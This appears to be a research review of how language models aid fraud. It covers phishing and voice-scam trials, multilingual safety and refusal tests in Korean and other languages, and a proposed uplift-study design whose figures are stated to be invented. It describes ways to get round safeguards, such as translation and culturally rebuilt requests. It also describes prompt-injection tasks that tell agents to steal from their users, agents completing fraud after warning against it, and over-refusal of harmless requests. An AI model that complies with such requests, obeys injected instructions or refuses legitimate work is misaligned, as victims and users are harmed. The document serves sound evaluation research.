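*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, tested 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig as part of the university's phishing training. The researchers searched the web using each person's email address, and language models turned the results into a profile and then an email. Of the people who received these emails, 10.0% clicked, compared with 4.1% for a generic email written by a person and 3.7% for one written by GPT-4o. Personalised emails that a researcher wrote by hand to 100 people had a click rate of 24.2%.

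Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation with language models almost triples the click rate, but the real effect is probably smaller. Only people with public information online could receive a personalised email, while most of the generic emails went to people without any. Some of those people may rarely use their work email or may have inactive accounts, which would lower the click rate for generic emails. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information, and the published click rates for them average about 6%. Compared with that group, personalisation raised the click rate by roughly 70%, which is still too large a difference to put down to chance.

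The comparison with human writing is also fairer than in the 101-person trial. The researchers chose the 100 recipients at random from people who had public information available. The human author, a senior researcher with phishing expertise, was limited to the same information and invented senders as the models. The author spent five minutes researching and two minutes writing for each person, and did 2.4 times as well as the models.

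This suggests that the AI emails in the earlier trial may have done as well as the experts' emails because they contained more personal information, rather than because Claude wrote as well as the experts. But the Braunschweig emails also came from weaker models, small open-weight ones running on the researchers' own hardware, and ChatGPT produced better profiles in a small side test. An up-to-date commercial model might close much of the gap with the human author.

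A scammer might prefer even the weaker models, which cost about three cents per email, or 30 cents per click. A person takes seven minutes to write an email, which costs about 26 cents at the global average wage, or $1.08 per click, and a skilled fraudster would probably expect more than that wage. The model is better for someone with millions of addresses, but a human author is better if the list of worthwhile targets is short, because each failed email may use up a target.

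The university had warned its staff a week before the trial that phishing tests were coming, which probably lowered the click rates. It had also set its spam filter to let the emails through, which could have raised the rates, but the filter would have made little difference. When the researchers ran 3,949 of the emails through the university's commercial filter, it flagged one.

### Does more personal detail persuade more people?

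In Braunschweig, the personalised emails worked worst on the people the models had the most information about. Czybik and colleagues divided recipients into three groups by profile length. Click rates were 12.7% for short profiles, 12.1% for medium and 6.3% for long. Generic emails did almost as well among people with long profiles, at 5% to 6%, so personalisation achieved very little for that group.

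One possible explanation is that the models handled long profiles badly. They copied specific facts when they had only a few, but paraphrased and generalised when they had many, so the emails became vaguer. Another is that people with long profiles respond differently. A well-known professor may receive so many conference invitations that one more attracts no interest. The researchers didn't assign the amount of information at random, so the trial can't show which explanation is right.

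In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of information used to write phishing emails. They asked 180 working adults in the United States for facts about their jobs. GPT-4o used these facts to write each person eight emails, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants knew the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

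| Information given to the model | Convincingness, out of 100 | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

More detail raised convincingness by about eight points on average, a small gain compared with the typical spread of about 30 points between individual ratings. Only the highest level of detail had a clear effect on the intention to click.

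That effect may also depend on how the email used the details. At the highest level, 300 of the 358 emails came from a named person who mentioned the participant's real coworker, and participants said they would open the link in 47.3% of them. Subtracting these from the total shows that participants would have opened the link in about 12 of the other 58 emails, or 21%, a lower rate than for emails that mentioned only an employer. The model chose the senders itself, and 58 emails are not many, so this is only weak evidence that a well-placed familiar name matters more than the number of facts.

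Personal details can backfire. Participants gave them as a reason for suspicion in 109 of 329 comments about such details. One email asked a recipient who didn't write lesson plans to bring them. Other emails had accurate details but came through the wrong channel. Of 62 comments about the channel, 58 were negative, for instance because a real colleague would have used Microsoft Teams or phoned.

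Personalisation may also make phishing harder for an organisation to notice. Among participants who would not open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest. More people chose simply to delete it, which does not warn other recipients.

### Six AI voices and five stories

*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) showed that software could carry out the steps of common scams by voice without a human operator. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested an automated caller on 240 people, and 52% disclosed information. The rate was 77% among people who had not been told of the risks and 33% among those given the strongest warning.

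In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial, though it measured ratings and intentions. They surveyed 4,100 adults in the United States and interviewed 12 people. They compared voice models from Google, OpenAI, Meta, Sesame, Play.AI and ElevenLabs with human voices. The calls used five stories, about a MasterCard account, a Gmail account, a charitable donation, a grandmother and the police, and a sister in distress.

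The researchers assigned participants at random to 37 conditions, which differed in voice, story and format. Each participant heard one recording or read one transcript, then rated the caller and said whether they would comply. Because no participant spoke to the caller, the trial didn't test whether an AI could answer an unexpected question or keep a frightened person on the line, which is much of what callers do in the South Korean scams.

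On average, 16.5% of participants said they would comply with an AI caller or were unsure. The rate depended heavily on the story. The table compares the odds of complying, meaning the number of people who would or might comply divided by the number who would not.

| Story | Odds of complying, compared with the MasterCard call |
|---|---|
| Gmail account | No clear difference |
| Donation | 3 times as high |
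| Grandmother and police | 3.1 times as high |
| Sister in distress | 5.3 times as high |

The sister story reached 36.1%, which implies a rate of just under 10% for the MasterCard call. It used a voice cloned with ElevenLabs' software, so the effect of the story is hard to separate from that of the voice. The donation story is better evidence of a story's effect, because the same five AI voices also delivered the MasterCard and Gmail calls, and a different story was enough to triple the odds. People may also agree to a donation more readily because it seems to put less at risk than handing over account details.

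In recordings without a scam, listeners found Sesame's standard voice and a cloned ElevenLabs voice as human-sounding as a real person. In the scam recordings, some models, most notably Sesame's, were rated about as highly as human callers, and occasionally slightly higher. The donation story achieved 32.6% compliance with a human voice, not far below the 36.1% for the cloned sister. The trial had no callers with a strong foreign accent, so it doesn't show how much AI voices would help a gang without native speakers.

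Listeners called most voices artificial, including the human ones. They correctly identified AI voices about 70% of the time, but human voices only 24% to 46% of the time. In a much smaller study, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people listened to 16 recordings of human and AI voices reading the same scam scripts. Their accuracy was close to chance, although they were moderately to highly confident in their answers.

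Recognising an AI voice may not protect people much. In the 4,100-person trial, how persuasive listeners found the caller predicted compliance better than anything else the researchers measured, whether or not listeners thought the caller was an AI. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the same person answered both questions, on persuasiveness and compliance, about the same recording. Someone who has decided to comply will probably also describe the caller as persuasive.

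### Are AI callers cheaper?

Heiding and colleagues argue that AI voice phishing is currently dangerous mainly because it is cheap, not because AI is superhumanly persuasive. They estimate that a scam operation would lose about $27 an hour using a human caller paid US wages. Three of the six AI models would earn it between about $1 and $3 an hour, and the other three would lose money. Using the best model, a single line would have to call continuously for 226 days to recover the system's development cost, again estimated at $16,120. A gang could shorten that time by running many lines at once.

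These estimates also depend on how many people who say "yes" or "unsure" in a survey would really send money, which the trial could not measure. People might be more cautious when their own savings are at stake, or less cautious because they are not in a study and a skilled caller has time to persuade them.

The assumed wage matters just as much. If the $27 loss assumes the same US wage as the email trial, $34.55 an hour, a human caller brings in roughly $7.50 an hour. At the global average wage of $2.25, that caller would yield a profit of about $5 an hour, more than any of the AI voices. This rough calculation fits the scam insiders' view that trafficked labour was still cheaper than full automation. Prices for voice models may have fallen since the researchers made their estimates.

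### From individuals to countries

None of these trials reports using an Asian language or imitating an Asian institution, so their click and compliance rates can't serve as estimates for South Korea, Japan or Singapore. People there have heard different warnings, and a fake prosecutor makes very different requests from those of a fake conference organiser.

Personal details helped when they fitted the recipient's working life and hurt when they didn't, and the same is probably true, at least in part, of details about a country's agencies and manners. A caller who poses as a Korean prosecutor but names the wrong office makes much the same mistake as the email about lesson plans. The comments about channels are also relevant, since a polite Japanese message written by a model may still fail if the institution it imitates would never send such a message on LINE.

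Tailoring a scam to a person requires new research for each target, so a model that does the research for a few cents saves money every time. But a gang can learn about a country once and use that knowledge on everyone in it. The gang that called itself "Prosecutor Kim Min-su" did not have to relearn the Korean justice system for its 250th victim. The savings in the email trials are therefore weak evidence of how much an established gang would gain from a model's local knowledge.

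A Korean or Japanese gang could use a model to personalise a story that already fits the country, by adding the victim's employer, colleagues or recent purchases. The email trials are more relevant to this use, but their participants either had public profiles, mostly at universities, or supplied the facts themselves. A scammer targeting retired people may find much less about them online, and would probably have to rely on stolen or bought data.

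Researchers have paid some attention to local accents, at least in Britain. Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud* describes an experiment with Scottish-sounding voices. Warning people about what AI voices can do made them less likely to mistake an AI voice for a real person, but no better at telling the two apart, because they had become more suspicious of both. In South Korea, a similar warning might make people hang up on more fake prosecutors, but also on real investigators who phone to arrange an interview.

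## Testing models in Asian languages and local settings

Developers train language models to refuse requests for help with fraud, but they do much of this training in English, so a scammer might get help in Korean or Khmer that the same model would refuse in English. Some researchers check for this by translating English test requests into other languages, while others write requests based on a country's laws, news and institutions.

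In these tests, some models were more willing to help in Korean than in English and others less, depending partly on how researchers phrased the request. Models also refused more harmless requests in Korean. None of the tests measures uplift, because a model may refuse to write a scam but still translate one, or agree and produce nothing a gang could use.

### The same fraud tasks in nine languages

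Government AI institutes from Singapore, Japan, South Korea and several other countries jointly tested how well models' safeguards work in languages other than English. They gave two models the same tasks in English and eight other languages (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). The models worked as agents, meaning they could write text and also use software tools, for example to send an email or make a payment. The tools were simulations, so no real money moved.

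Each language had 77 fraud tasks. In 64, a user asked for something harmful, such as a phishing email or a false identity, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. In the other 13, the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page that the agent opened contained a hidden instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger, and the agent passed if it did not follow it. Those 13 tasks test whether criminals can trick an agent into stealing from its own user, which is a different problem from helping a scammer write to victims.

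Seah and colleagues do not name the models. Agent A was a large closed model, and agent B was a smaller open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Human annotators decided whether each agent had passed. Two other models, judges C and D, assessed the same responses.

| Fraud tasks | Agent A passed | Agent B passed | Judge C disagreed with people | Judge D disagreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
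| English | about 52% | about 40% | 12% | 16% |
| French | 44% | 45% | 10% | 14% |
| Hindi | 44% | 27% | 27% | 44% |
| Japanese | about 48% | about 30% | n/a | n/a |
| Kiswahili | 49% | 16% | 30% | 38% |
| Korean | 34% | 22% | 9% | 16% |
| Mandarin | about 33% | about 25% | 34% | 45% |

The pass rates for English, Japanese and Mandarin are estimates calculated from separate rates for the two kinds of task. The agents' pass rates were 17 and 15 percentage points lower in Farsi than in English.

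Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages, with agent A doing best in English and agent B in French. They warn against relying on small differences. They ran each of the 77 tasks only once, and each task accounts for 1.3 percentage points of the score.

The evidence that safeguards were weaker in Korean is better than it looks from the percentages, because the Korean team compared verdicts on the same task in both languages. It did this for the fraud tasks and for a second set about leaks of sensitive information. Of 239 pairs, 180 had the same verdict in both languages, 50 passed only in English, and 9 passed only in Korean. A split that uneven is very unlikely to be chance, although faulty translation may have caused some of the failures.

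The Korean team also noticed that the agents asked for clarification or confirmation more often in English than in Korean, where they tended to go ahead. Sometimes an agent warned against a task and then carried it out anyway.

Agents sometimes failed a test by completing only part of the fraud. In Telugu, an Indian language, agents A and B left 36% and 22% of the fraud tasks partly finished, compared with 14% and 6% in English. The Canadian team similarly found that agents working in Farsi often began a harmful task but could not use the tools. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

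Some agents seemed to detect that the setting was artificial. One generated false personal data while advising the user to treat such simulations responsibly. A model that treats a task as an exercise may behave differently in real use.

### Models as judges

Human annotation is slow, so the other tests described below rely heavily on models to judge responses. The joint exercise gives reason to be careful with this method. The models' judgments differed from people's on 9% to 16% of the fraud tasks in English, French and Korean, and on 27% to 45% in Hindi, Kiswahili and Mandarin.

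The judges were usually too lenient. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and the judges treated the request as harmless. In Japanese, one judge gave agent A a pass rate of 63% on the harmful fraud requests, while people gave it 53%. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than people. Errors this large can make two languages appear to differ when they don't, or hide a real difference.

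The Korean team ran into this problem in a side experiment that used only model judges. Larger models generally passed more tasks than smaller versions of the same model, but in one case the larger version passed fewer fraud tasks. The team could not tell whether that model was less safe or the judge had mislabelled its responses.

### What translation leaves out

Most of the tasks in the joint exercise came from English-language test sets. Translating a task does not change the institutions, payment methods and social norms it assumes. For example, one task asked the agent to invent a person and apply for a US Social Security number. Even in perfect Korean, that request is of no use to a gang targeting South Koreans.

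Some teams went further. The Hindi translators replaced a Kenyan phone company and its mobile payment service with Indian equivalents. But Seah and colleagues acknowledge that the teams did not make such changes throughout.

One task from Kenya was to pose as customer service for Safaricom, the Kenyan phone company, and get a customer to change a payment PIN through a fake link. Both agents refused in English and complied in Telugu. The safeguard failed, but few Telugu speakers have a Safaricom account, so the message would probably be useless to a scammer.

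A model may also add local details that the translator left out. One agent, asked in Hindi for a false identity, replied in English but still invented an Indian name. But a name is much easier to get right than the way a prosecutor's office contacts a suspect.

### Rebuilding English requests for Korea

In *CAGE*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) kept the purpose of harmful English requests but replaced their content with Korean material. They first collected requests from six English test sets and sorted them into 12 categories and 53 narrower types. To reduce labelling errors, they kept a request only if six language models agreed on its type, and people then checked the labels.

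Next, they rewrote each request to make its essential parts explicit, then replaced those parts with labelled gaps. A false rumour that world leaders colonised Mars in 2023, for example, becomes a rumour about a "fake event" at a certain "time". For requests about illegal activities, the gaps are the act, its target, the method and the circumstances. The researchers call the result a semantic mold, which specifies what a request must mean but not how to word it.

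Finally, a language model fills the gaps with Korean material and writes a new request in Korean. For crimes, the material comes from Korean statutes, decrees and court decisions. For fast-changing subjects such as hate speech, software collects material from news sites and online communities. People check only whether each piece of material is usable. For example, a request about impersonating an official could keep its purpose but refer to a Korean agency and an offence under Korean law.

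The researchers used this method to build KoRSET, a set of 8,161 Korean requests. It has no separate category for fraud. The category where fraud fits best, illegal activities, contains 533 requests, or 6.5% of the set.

Kim and colleagues tested the method by comparing CAGE requests with direct translations and with versions that GPT-4.1 had adapted to Korea from its own knowledge, using 1,200 requests of each kind. The table shows how often requests without any trick to get around safeguards led to a harmful response.

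| Model | Direct translation | Adapted by GPT-4.1 | CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 28.2% | 32.4% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14.6% | 18.5% | 25.3% |
| Gemma 2 | 14.6% | 9.8% | 20.1% |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 11.9% | 18.1% | 23.1% |

CAGE requests drew harmful responses more often from every model. Asking GPT-4.1 to make the requests Korean worked less well than CAGE, and with Gemma 2 it worked less well than plain translation. All four tested models are small, open-weight and now well out of date, so the differences between the columns are more useful than the rates themselves.

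CAGE requests are also more detailed than translations, and the extra detail might explain their success. To test this, the researchers compared general and detailed requests in English with a Western setting and in Korean with a Korean setting. With Llama 3.1, detail reduced harmful responses in English from 16.7% to 8.6% but raised them in Korean from 32.4% to 43.8%. EXAONE, which specialises in Korean, gave harmful responses to detailed requests about equally often in both languages, at 21.9% and 23.1%.

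The researchers conclude that models trained mainly on English fail because they lack cultural knowledge. The experiment can't establish that, because the language and the country changed together. Llama 3.1 may be worse at recognising harmful requests in Korean, whichever country they concern.

Local content may also matter less for fraud than for other harms. The researchers tried CAGE in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, on two Gemma 3 models. The smaller model's rate of harmful responses rose from 2.7% to 35.1% for security threats, but only from 19.2% to 22.8% for illegal activities. The larger model's rate for illegal activities rose from 10.5% to 19.2%. With 600 requests spread over 12 categories, a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance.

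### Local topics, few of them about fraud

Researchers can also build tests from what worries people in a country. For *KSAFE-MM*, another team from Korea University and the phone company KT (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) drew on 98 Korean social issues and posts from a Korean online forum. Each of its 14,135 test items pairs a written request with an image. A small part of the test set adapts an English test, and the rest uses Korean topics.

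Asia Business Daily's *KT Unveils Korea-Specific AI Benchmark Covering Rental Fraud and Dokdo Dispute* mentions rental fraud in its headline. Many South Korean tenants pay a large deposit, called *jeonse*, instead of monthly rent, and in a typical rental fraud they never get it back. But the rental fraud topic Kim and colleagues give as an example is about hardship and suicides among victims, and they file it under self-harm. It tests how a model talks about victims, not whether the model would help a landlord defraud tenants.

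A more relevant topic is advertisements that present collecting or transferring voice phishing money as well-paid part-time work. It belongs to the category for illegal or unethical behaviour, which has 1,646 items (11.6% of the total), only some of which concern fraud.

On the Korean topics in this category, the share of harmful responses ranged from 13% for HyperCLOVA X THINK, a Korean model, to 60% for the larger of two Gemma models. Such figures depend heavily on the judging rule. Kim and colleagues used two models as judges and counted a response as harmful if either objected, which gave an average of 30.9% on the Korean topics across all models and categories. Requiring both judges to object would lower that average to 13.8%.

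The team also tested three content filters, which missed 19% to 35% of the items on Korean topics and 23% to 53% of the items adapted from English. Two of the three did better on the Korean topics, which is surprising if local content is harder to recognise. The reason may be that about nine in ten requests on Korean topics use known tricks for getting round safeguards, which could have alerted the filters. Kim and colleagues warn against attributing gaps between the two parts of the set to culture, because the parts differ in so many ways.

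In *KT Unveils AI Safety Benchmark Reflecting Korean Culture*, the journalist Kim (2026) reports KT's claim that the method can produce local tests quickly, even without experts from the country concerned. The evidence for this claim is thin. Native Korean speakers checked the Korean items, but the team relied on Google's Gemini to check the 1,100 requests in a Japanese pilot. Most models gave slightly fewer harmful responses in Japanese, but without Japanese reviewers, it is hard to know whether the requests reflect risks that people in Japan face.

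Researchers in Singapore and the rest of Southeast Asia have concentrated on content filters. A filter trained on little Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English, may flag harmless slang as abuse or miss a real threat. *RabakBench* (2025) has more than 5,000 examples in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, but none of its six categories of harm is specific to fraud. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) covers eight languages, and filters did worse on its Southeast Asian texts than on English ones. SEA-Guard, a family of filters trained on material from the region, is meant to close that gap.

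### Changing the language and the country separately

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) avoids CAGE's problem of changing language and country together. The researchers, from Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, used 1,235 harmful requests. Of these, 135 concern counterfeiting, financial fraud and impersonation, and another 98 concern privacy violations and scams. These two groups make up 19% of the set, although not all of their requests are about fraud.

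The team wrote four versions of each of the 670 requests that mention particular institutions, people or places. Two are about the United States and two are about South Korea, with one in English and one in Korean for each country. Human translators chose the Korean equivalents and kept the purpose of each request the same.

Model judges scored each answer from 0 to 100 using a checklist of harmful details. More serious details counted for more, and a refusal scored 0. Across 14 models, translating a request into Korean lowered the score by about 10 points on average, and setting it in South Korea lowered it by about 4. For requests about criminal activity, which include fraud, translation lowered the score by 12.8 points. By contrast, CAGE and the Korean part of the joint exercise had found models to be less safe in Korean.

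The wording of the requests explains part of the contradiction. Many used role play, emotional appeals and other tricks that their writers had refined against mostly American models, and these can work less well in translation. Lee and colleagues therefore removed the tricks and asked plainly. Closed models still complied 4.5 percentage points less often in Korean, while the five general-purpose open-weight models complied 6.0 points more often.

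The CAGE results above come from open-weight models answering plain requests, so they fit this pattern. The joint exercise fits less well, because agent A was a closed model and still failed more often in Korean. That model may be an exception, or safeguards may work differently when a model acts through tools.

The effect of language also depends on which country the request is about. For two Korean models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, switching to Korean lowered the score by about seven points less when the request was about South Korea than when it was about the United States. A test that only translated American requests would therefore overestimate how much switching to Korean improves these models' safety on requests about South Korea.

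The English requests about South Korea may be the best guide to the answers a foreign gang would get. A Chinese-speaking worker who uses ChatGPT to write to people in Japan probably instructs it in Chinese, so a test in Japanese would miss those requests. All 14 models gave less harmful answers to English requests about South Korea than to the matching requests about the United States. The models may have had less knowledge of South Korea or answered more cautiously. Translators may also have made the requests less effective when they changed the requests' details.

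### Harmless requests that models refuse

A model can look safer by refusing more requests of every kind, including those from people who want to prevent fraud. Lee and colleagues therefore paired each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar subject. One of the harmless requests came from someone who wanted to protect their family after a scammer got their grandmother's Social Security number.

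| Version of the request | Harmful, refused by closed models | Harmless, refused by closed models | Harmful, refused by open models | Harmless, refused by open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, American or no setting | 61.2% | 7.0% | 23.2% | 4.6% |
| Korean, American or no setting | 65.9% | 11.3% | 26.5% | 5.9% |
| English, Korean setting | 63.7% | 10.9% | 25.4% | 6.7% |
| Korean, Korean setting | 68.2% | 14.7% | 29.2% | 7.9% |

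The first two rows show the effect of language alone. Closed models refused 4.7 percentage points more of the harmful requests in Korean, but also 4.3 points more of the harmless ones, so they were only slightly better at distinguishing the two. Open models refused 3.3 points more of the harmful requests and 1.3 points more of the harmless ones. Refusals only partly explain the lower scores in Korean, because most models also gave fewer harmful details when they answered.

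KSAFE-MM has more extreme examples. HyperCLOVA X THINK gave the fewest harmful responses on Korean topics, but it refused 51% of the requests. A.X-4.0-VL-Light, another Korean model, refused only 2% and gave harmful responses to 43%. KSAFE-MM also describes an exchange in which a model refused to translate people's statements about Dokdo, a group of islands that both South Korea and Japan claim, because the translation might cause an international conflict. An equally cautious model might refuse to translate a scam message for the police.

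Filter tests can hide the same problem. The Canadian team in the joint exercise ran a small filter called Granite Guardian on the fraud requests, and it flagged 99% of them in Telugu and all of them in Farsi. The team suggests using such a filter as an extra layer of protection. But the team reports no results for ordinary messages in either language, so these rates don't show whether the filter can distinguish fraud requests from ordinary messages.

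### Why a refusal rate does not measure uplift

A model fails these tests if it complies with a harmful fraud request, whether or not its answer helps anyone commit fraud. The joint exercise counted a half-finished fraud in Telugu as a failure even if the agent could not operate its tools. A model would also fail if it wrote a competent fake-prosecutor story for an established Korean gang that has had better stories for years.

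The French institute proposed recording how often an agent completes a harmful task and uses its tools successfully, and called these "uplift" metrics. These metrics are more informative than a refusal rate, but they don't compare the result with what a criminal could do without the model.

The judges for KoRSET and KSAFE-MM decided whether a response was harmful, not whether a Korean victim would believe it. A fake summons from the wrong agency could therefore count as harmful even if most South Koreans would spot the mistake.

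Refusal tests can also make a model look less useful to scammers than it is. The requests in these tests are mostly openly harmful or disguised versions of harmful ones, while the scam compounds that OpenAI has reported on mainly used ChatGPT to translate. Suppose a worker sends a model 1,000 messages a day, of which 990 are ordinary lines of chat to translate and 10 openly mention a scam. A model that refused only those 10 would score 100% on a refusal test and still translate 99% of the messages. The worker could reword the 10 refused messages or write them without help.

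A filter adapted to the local language would not stop the 990 translations, because each line is harmless by itself, as were the lines in the English romance scams that filters missed.

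## How a study could measure local uplift

Neither refusal tests nor the trials of emails and calls measure local uplift. A study could measure it by having people write scam-like messages for two countries, some using a model and some not, and testing the messages on residents of those countries. Nobody appears to have published such a study, so the design below is a proposal. Its layout, the measure D and all the success rates are invented. Parts taken from published guidance or earlier experiments are attributed to their sources.

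### Writers, tools and readers

A study could use South Korea as the local setting and the United States as the reference. Each writer produces one short message for each country in the name of an official body, asking the reader to do something harmless, such as enter a code to confirm an appointment. Researchers randomly assign half of the writers to use a language model. Each reader receives one message, and Y is the share of readers who comply.

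Some writers should be South Koreans and others outsiders, such as Mandarin speakers who know little Korean or English. A trial with only native writers would miss what may be the larger gain, making an outsider's message pass for an insider's. Suppose the messages for South Korea gave these results:

| Writer (invented results) | Without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean | 20% | 21% |
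| Outsider | 12% | 18% |

A gang with no Korean speakers gains six percentage points from the model. A gang that can hire South Koreans would lose two points by replacing them with outsiders who use the model, but might still do so if outsiders cost less.

The writers would be stand-ins for real scammers. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers with experience of human uplift trials, who said that studies of malicious users have to rely on stand-ins such as students. One also expected complete beginners with AI to show little uplift until they had learned to use it. Many compound workers use ChatGPT every day, so the writers should be regular users too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives may change performance dramatically. A bonus for each reader who complies would give the writers a reason to try hard.

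The control group gets web search, machine translation and published police warnings, which describe how the scams work. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving the control group the tools people normally have. Researchers would have to turn off AI answers in the search engine and choose translation software that doesn't use a language model. An established gang also has its own tested playbook, which the control group lacks, so the trial would probably overstate uplift for such a gang.

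Control writers may also cheat by using AI. One of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected this to be much more common than cheating in drug trials, where patients can't easily get the drug elsewhere. Others suggested giving people locked-down laptops, or letting them admit at the end, without penalty, that they had used AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving both groups the same interface, with the AI features disabled for the control group, and keeping people in their assigned group for the main analysis, whatever tools they used.

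Researchers should use the same version of the model throughout the study. One interviewee saw a model begin to refuse more requests while the team was still planning its study. Researchers should also count refusals as part of the result, because real scammers face them too. Vaccaro and colleagues would also add a group of messages that the model writes alone. If these worked as well as the messages outsiders wrote with the model's help, a gang could do without human writers.

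### Separating local help from general help

The extra local effect, D, is local uplift in South Korea minus uplift in the reference country:

D = [Y(model, local) − Y(control, local)] − [Y(model, reference) − Y(control, reference)]

| Invented case | South Korea, control to model | United States, control to model | Local uplift | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model helps only in South Korea | 12% to 20% | 12% to 12% | 8 points | 8 points |
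| Model helps equally in both | 12% to 20% | 12% to 20% | 8 points | 0 |
| Model helps more in the United States | 12% to 16% | 12% to 20% | 4 points | −4 points |

In the middle row, D is zero even though the model raised the number of South Koreans who comply by two thirds. The model might have made the messages clearer or more persuasive in ways that work anywhere. Korean police should therefore care mainly about local uplift. D shows only whether a result from the United States would be a good guide to South Korea.

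D could be positive even if the model's information about both countries were equally good, because a writer who learned some English at school but no Korean has more to gain from help in Korean. D also combines the effects of language and setting. A larger trial could separate them, as Lee and colleagues did for refusals.

Subtracting the result from each country's own control group removes general differences in how readily people comply, which can be large. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants either talked to a model that tried to influence their views on policies, investments or food supplements, or read one-sided information cards. People in India responded differently from people in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. But each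 comparison pooled the model and card groups, so it doesn't show that the model's effect differed by country. The researchers could get an estimate similar to D from the same data by first comparing those two groups within each country.

The result can also depend on whether a study subtracts success rates or divides them. Vaccaro and colleagues divide the success rate with AI by the rate without it. If a model raises compliance from 4% to 8% in South Korea and from 12% to 16% in the United States, D is zero, but the rate doubles in South Korea and grows by only a third in the United States. Researchers should choose the main measure before they see the data, and report both.

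### How many readers

Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists, and 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of a false detection if it doesn't. The number of readers per group is then approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (sum of p(1 − p) over the groups) / (effect)²

Here p is the success rate in each group. Detecting a rise from 12% to 20% in one country takes about 330 readers in each of two groups, since the sum is 0.1056 + 0.16 = 0.2656 and the effect is 0.08. Detecting a D of the same size, with the reference country at 12% in both groups, takes about 585 readers in each of four groups, since the sum is 0.16 + 3 × 0.1056 = 0.4768. The total rises from 660 to 2,340 because D depends on four uncertain rates instead of two. *Principles and Guidelines* gives a similar rule of thumb, that effects of this kind need about four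 times the sample.

| Effect to detect | Significance | Power | Readers per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local uplift of 8 points | 5% | 80% | 330 | 660 |
| D of 8 points | 5% | 80% | 585 | 2,340 |
| D of 8 points | 0.5% | 80% | 990 | 3,960 |
| D of 8 points | 5% | 95% | 970 | 3,880 |
| D of 4 points (US rises from 12% to 16%) | 5% | 80% | 2,480 | 9,920 |

The third row uses the stricter threshold that *Principles and Guidelines* recommends for new claims about AI, to avoid false alarms. The fourth uses the higher power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, because they think missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. Either choice increases the sample size by about two thirds. The last row may be the most realistic, since a model that helps in South Korea will probably help somewhat in the United States too.

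These numbers apply to one kind of writer. Testing whether D is eight points larger for outsiders than for South Koreans would take roughly 1,100 readers in each of eight groups. A study with a limited budget should focus on outsiders and include a smaller group of South Koreans for comparison.

Most uplift trials are far smaller. The median among those Paskov and colleagues discussed was 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. A trial using phone calls would also have to contact more people than it needs, because many won't respond. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023), a live caller posing as a government agent tried to reach 644 older Americans, and only 203 answered or called in. At that rate, researchers would have to try about 7,400 people to reach 2,340.

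A small trial that finds no effect is also weak evidence of safety. If 12% of readers complied in each group of 330, the true increase could still be five percentage points, or about 40% more victims. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want researchers who claim that a model is safe to show that any effect lies within limits set in advance. Their example of a worrying effect is a fivefold improvement. That threshold may suit biological weapons, but it is too high for fraud, where a scammer profits from every additional victim.

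*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes what people do rather than aim for statistical power, because regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. A good use of a fraud pilot would be to record which mistakes outsiders make in Korean and which of them the model removes. But description alone can't show whether fixing those mistakes makes more readers comply.

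### Why one script per group is not enough

If each group used a single message, the trial would compare individual messages rather than writers with and without a model. The Braunschweig phishing trial has this limitation because Czybik and colleagues sent one human-written generic email to about 2,200 people and one GPT-4o email to a similar number of others. The click rates were nearly equal, but a comparison of two emails is weak evidence about human and AI writing in general.

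Adding more readers can't solve this problem. Suppose the true success rates of scripts within each group have a standard deviation of five percentage points. With one script in each of the four groups, luck in the choice of scripts would typically move D by about ten points, which is more than the eight-point effect. Even an unlimited number of readers would not give 80% power with 12 scripts per group, but about 830 readers per group would be enough with 40 scripts per group. The true standard deviation may be higher than five points, since compliance in the voice trial varied by more than that from story to story.

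The scripts also need to come from many writers, because five messages by one writer are likely to resemble each other. A team that repeats the trial should use new scripts as well as new readers. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* makes this argument for psychology experiments and adds that a replication often needs a larger set of materials than the original.

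### Safer proxies

The trial needs a proxy, a safer outcome that stands in for theft.

| Proxy | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Native raters look for signs of a foreign writer | Fit with local language and institutions | Whether a frightened victim would notice the signs |
| Readers say whether they would comply | Persuasiveness | Whether they would really do it |
| Readers receive a harmless request | Actual behaviour | Whether they would risk their savings |
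| Researchers time the writers | Productivity | Whether the messages convince anyone |

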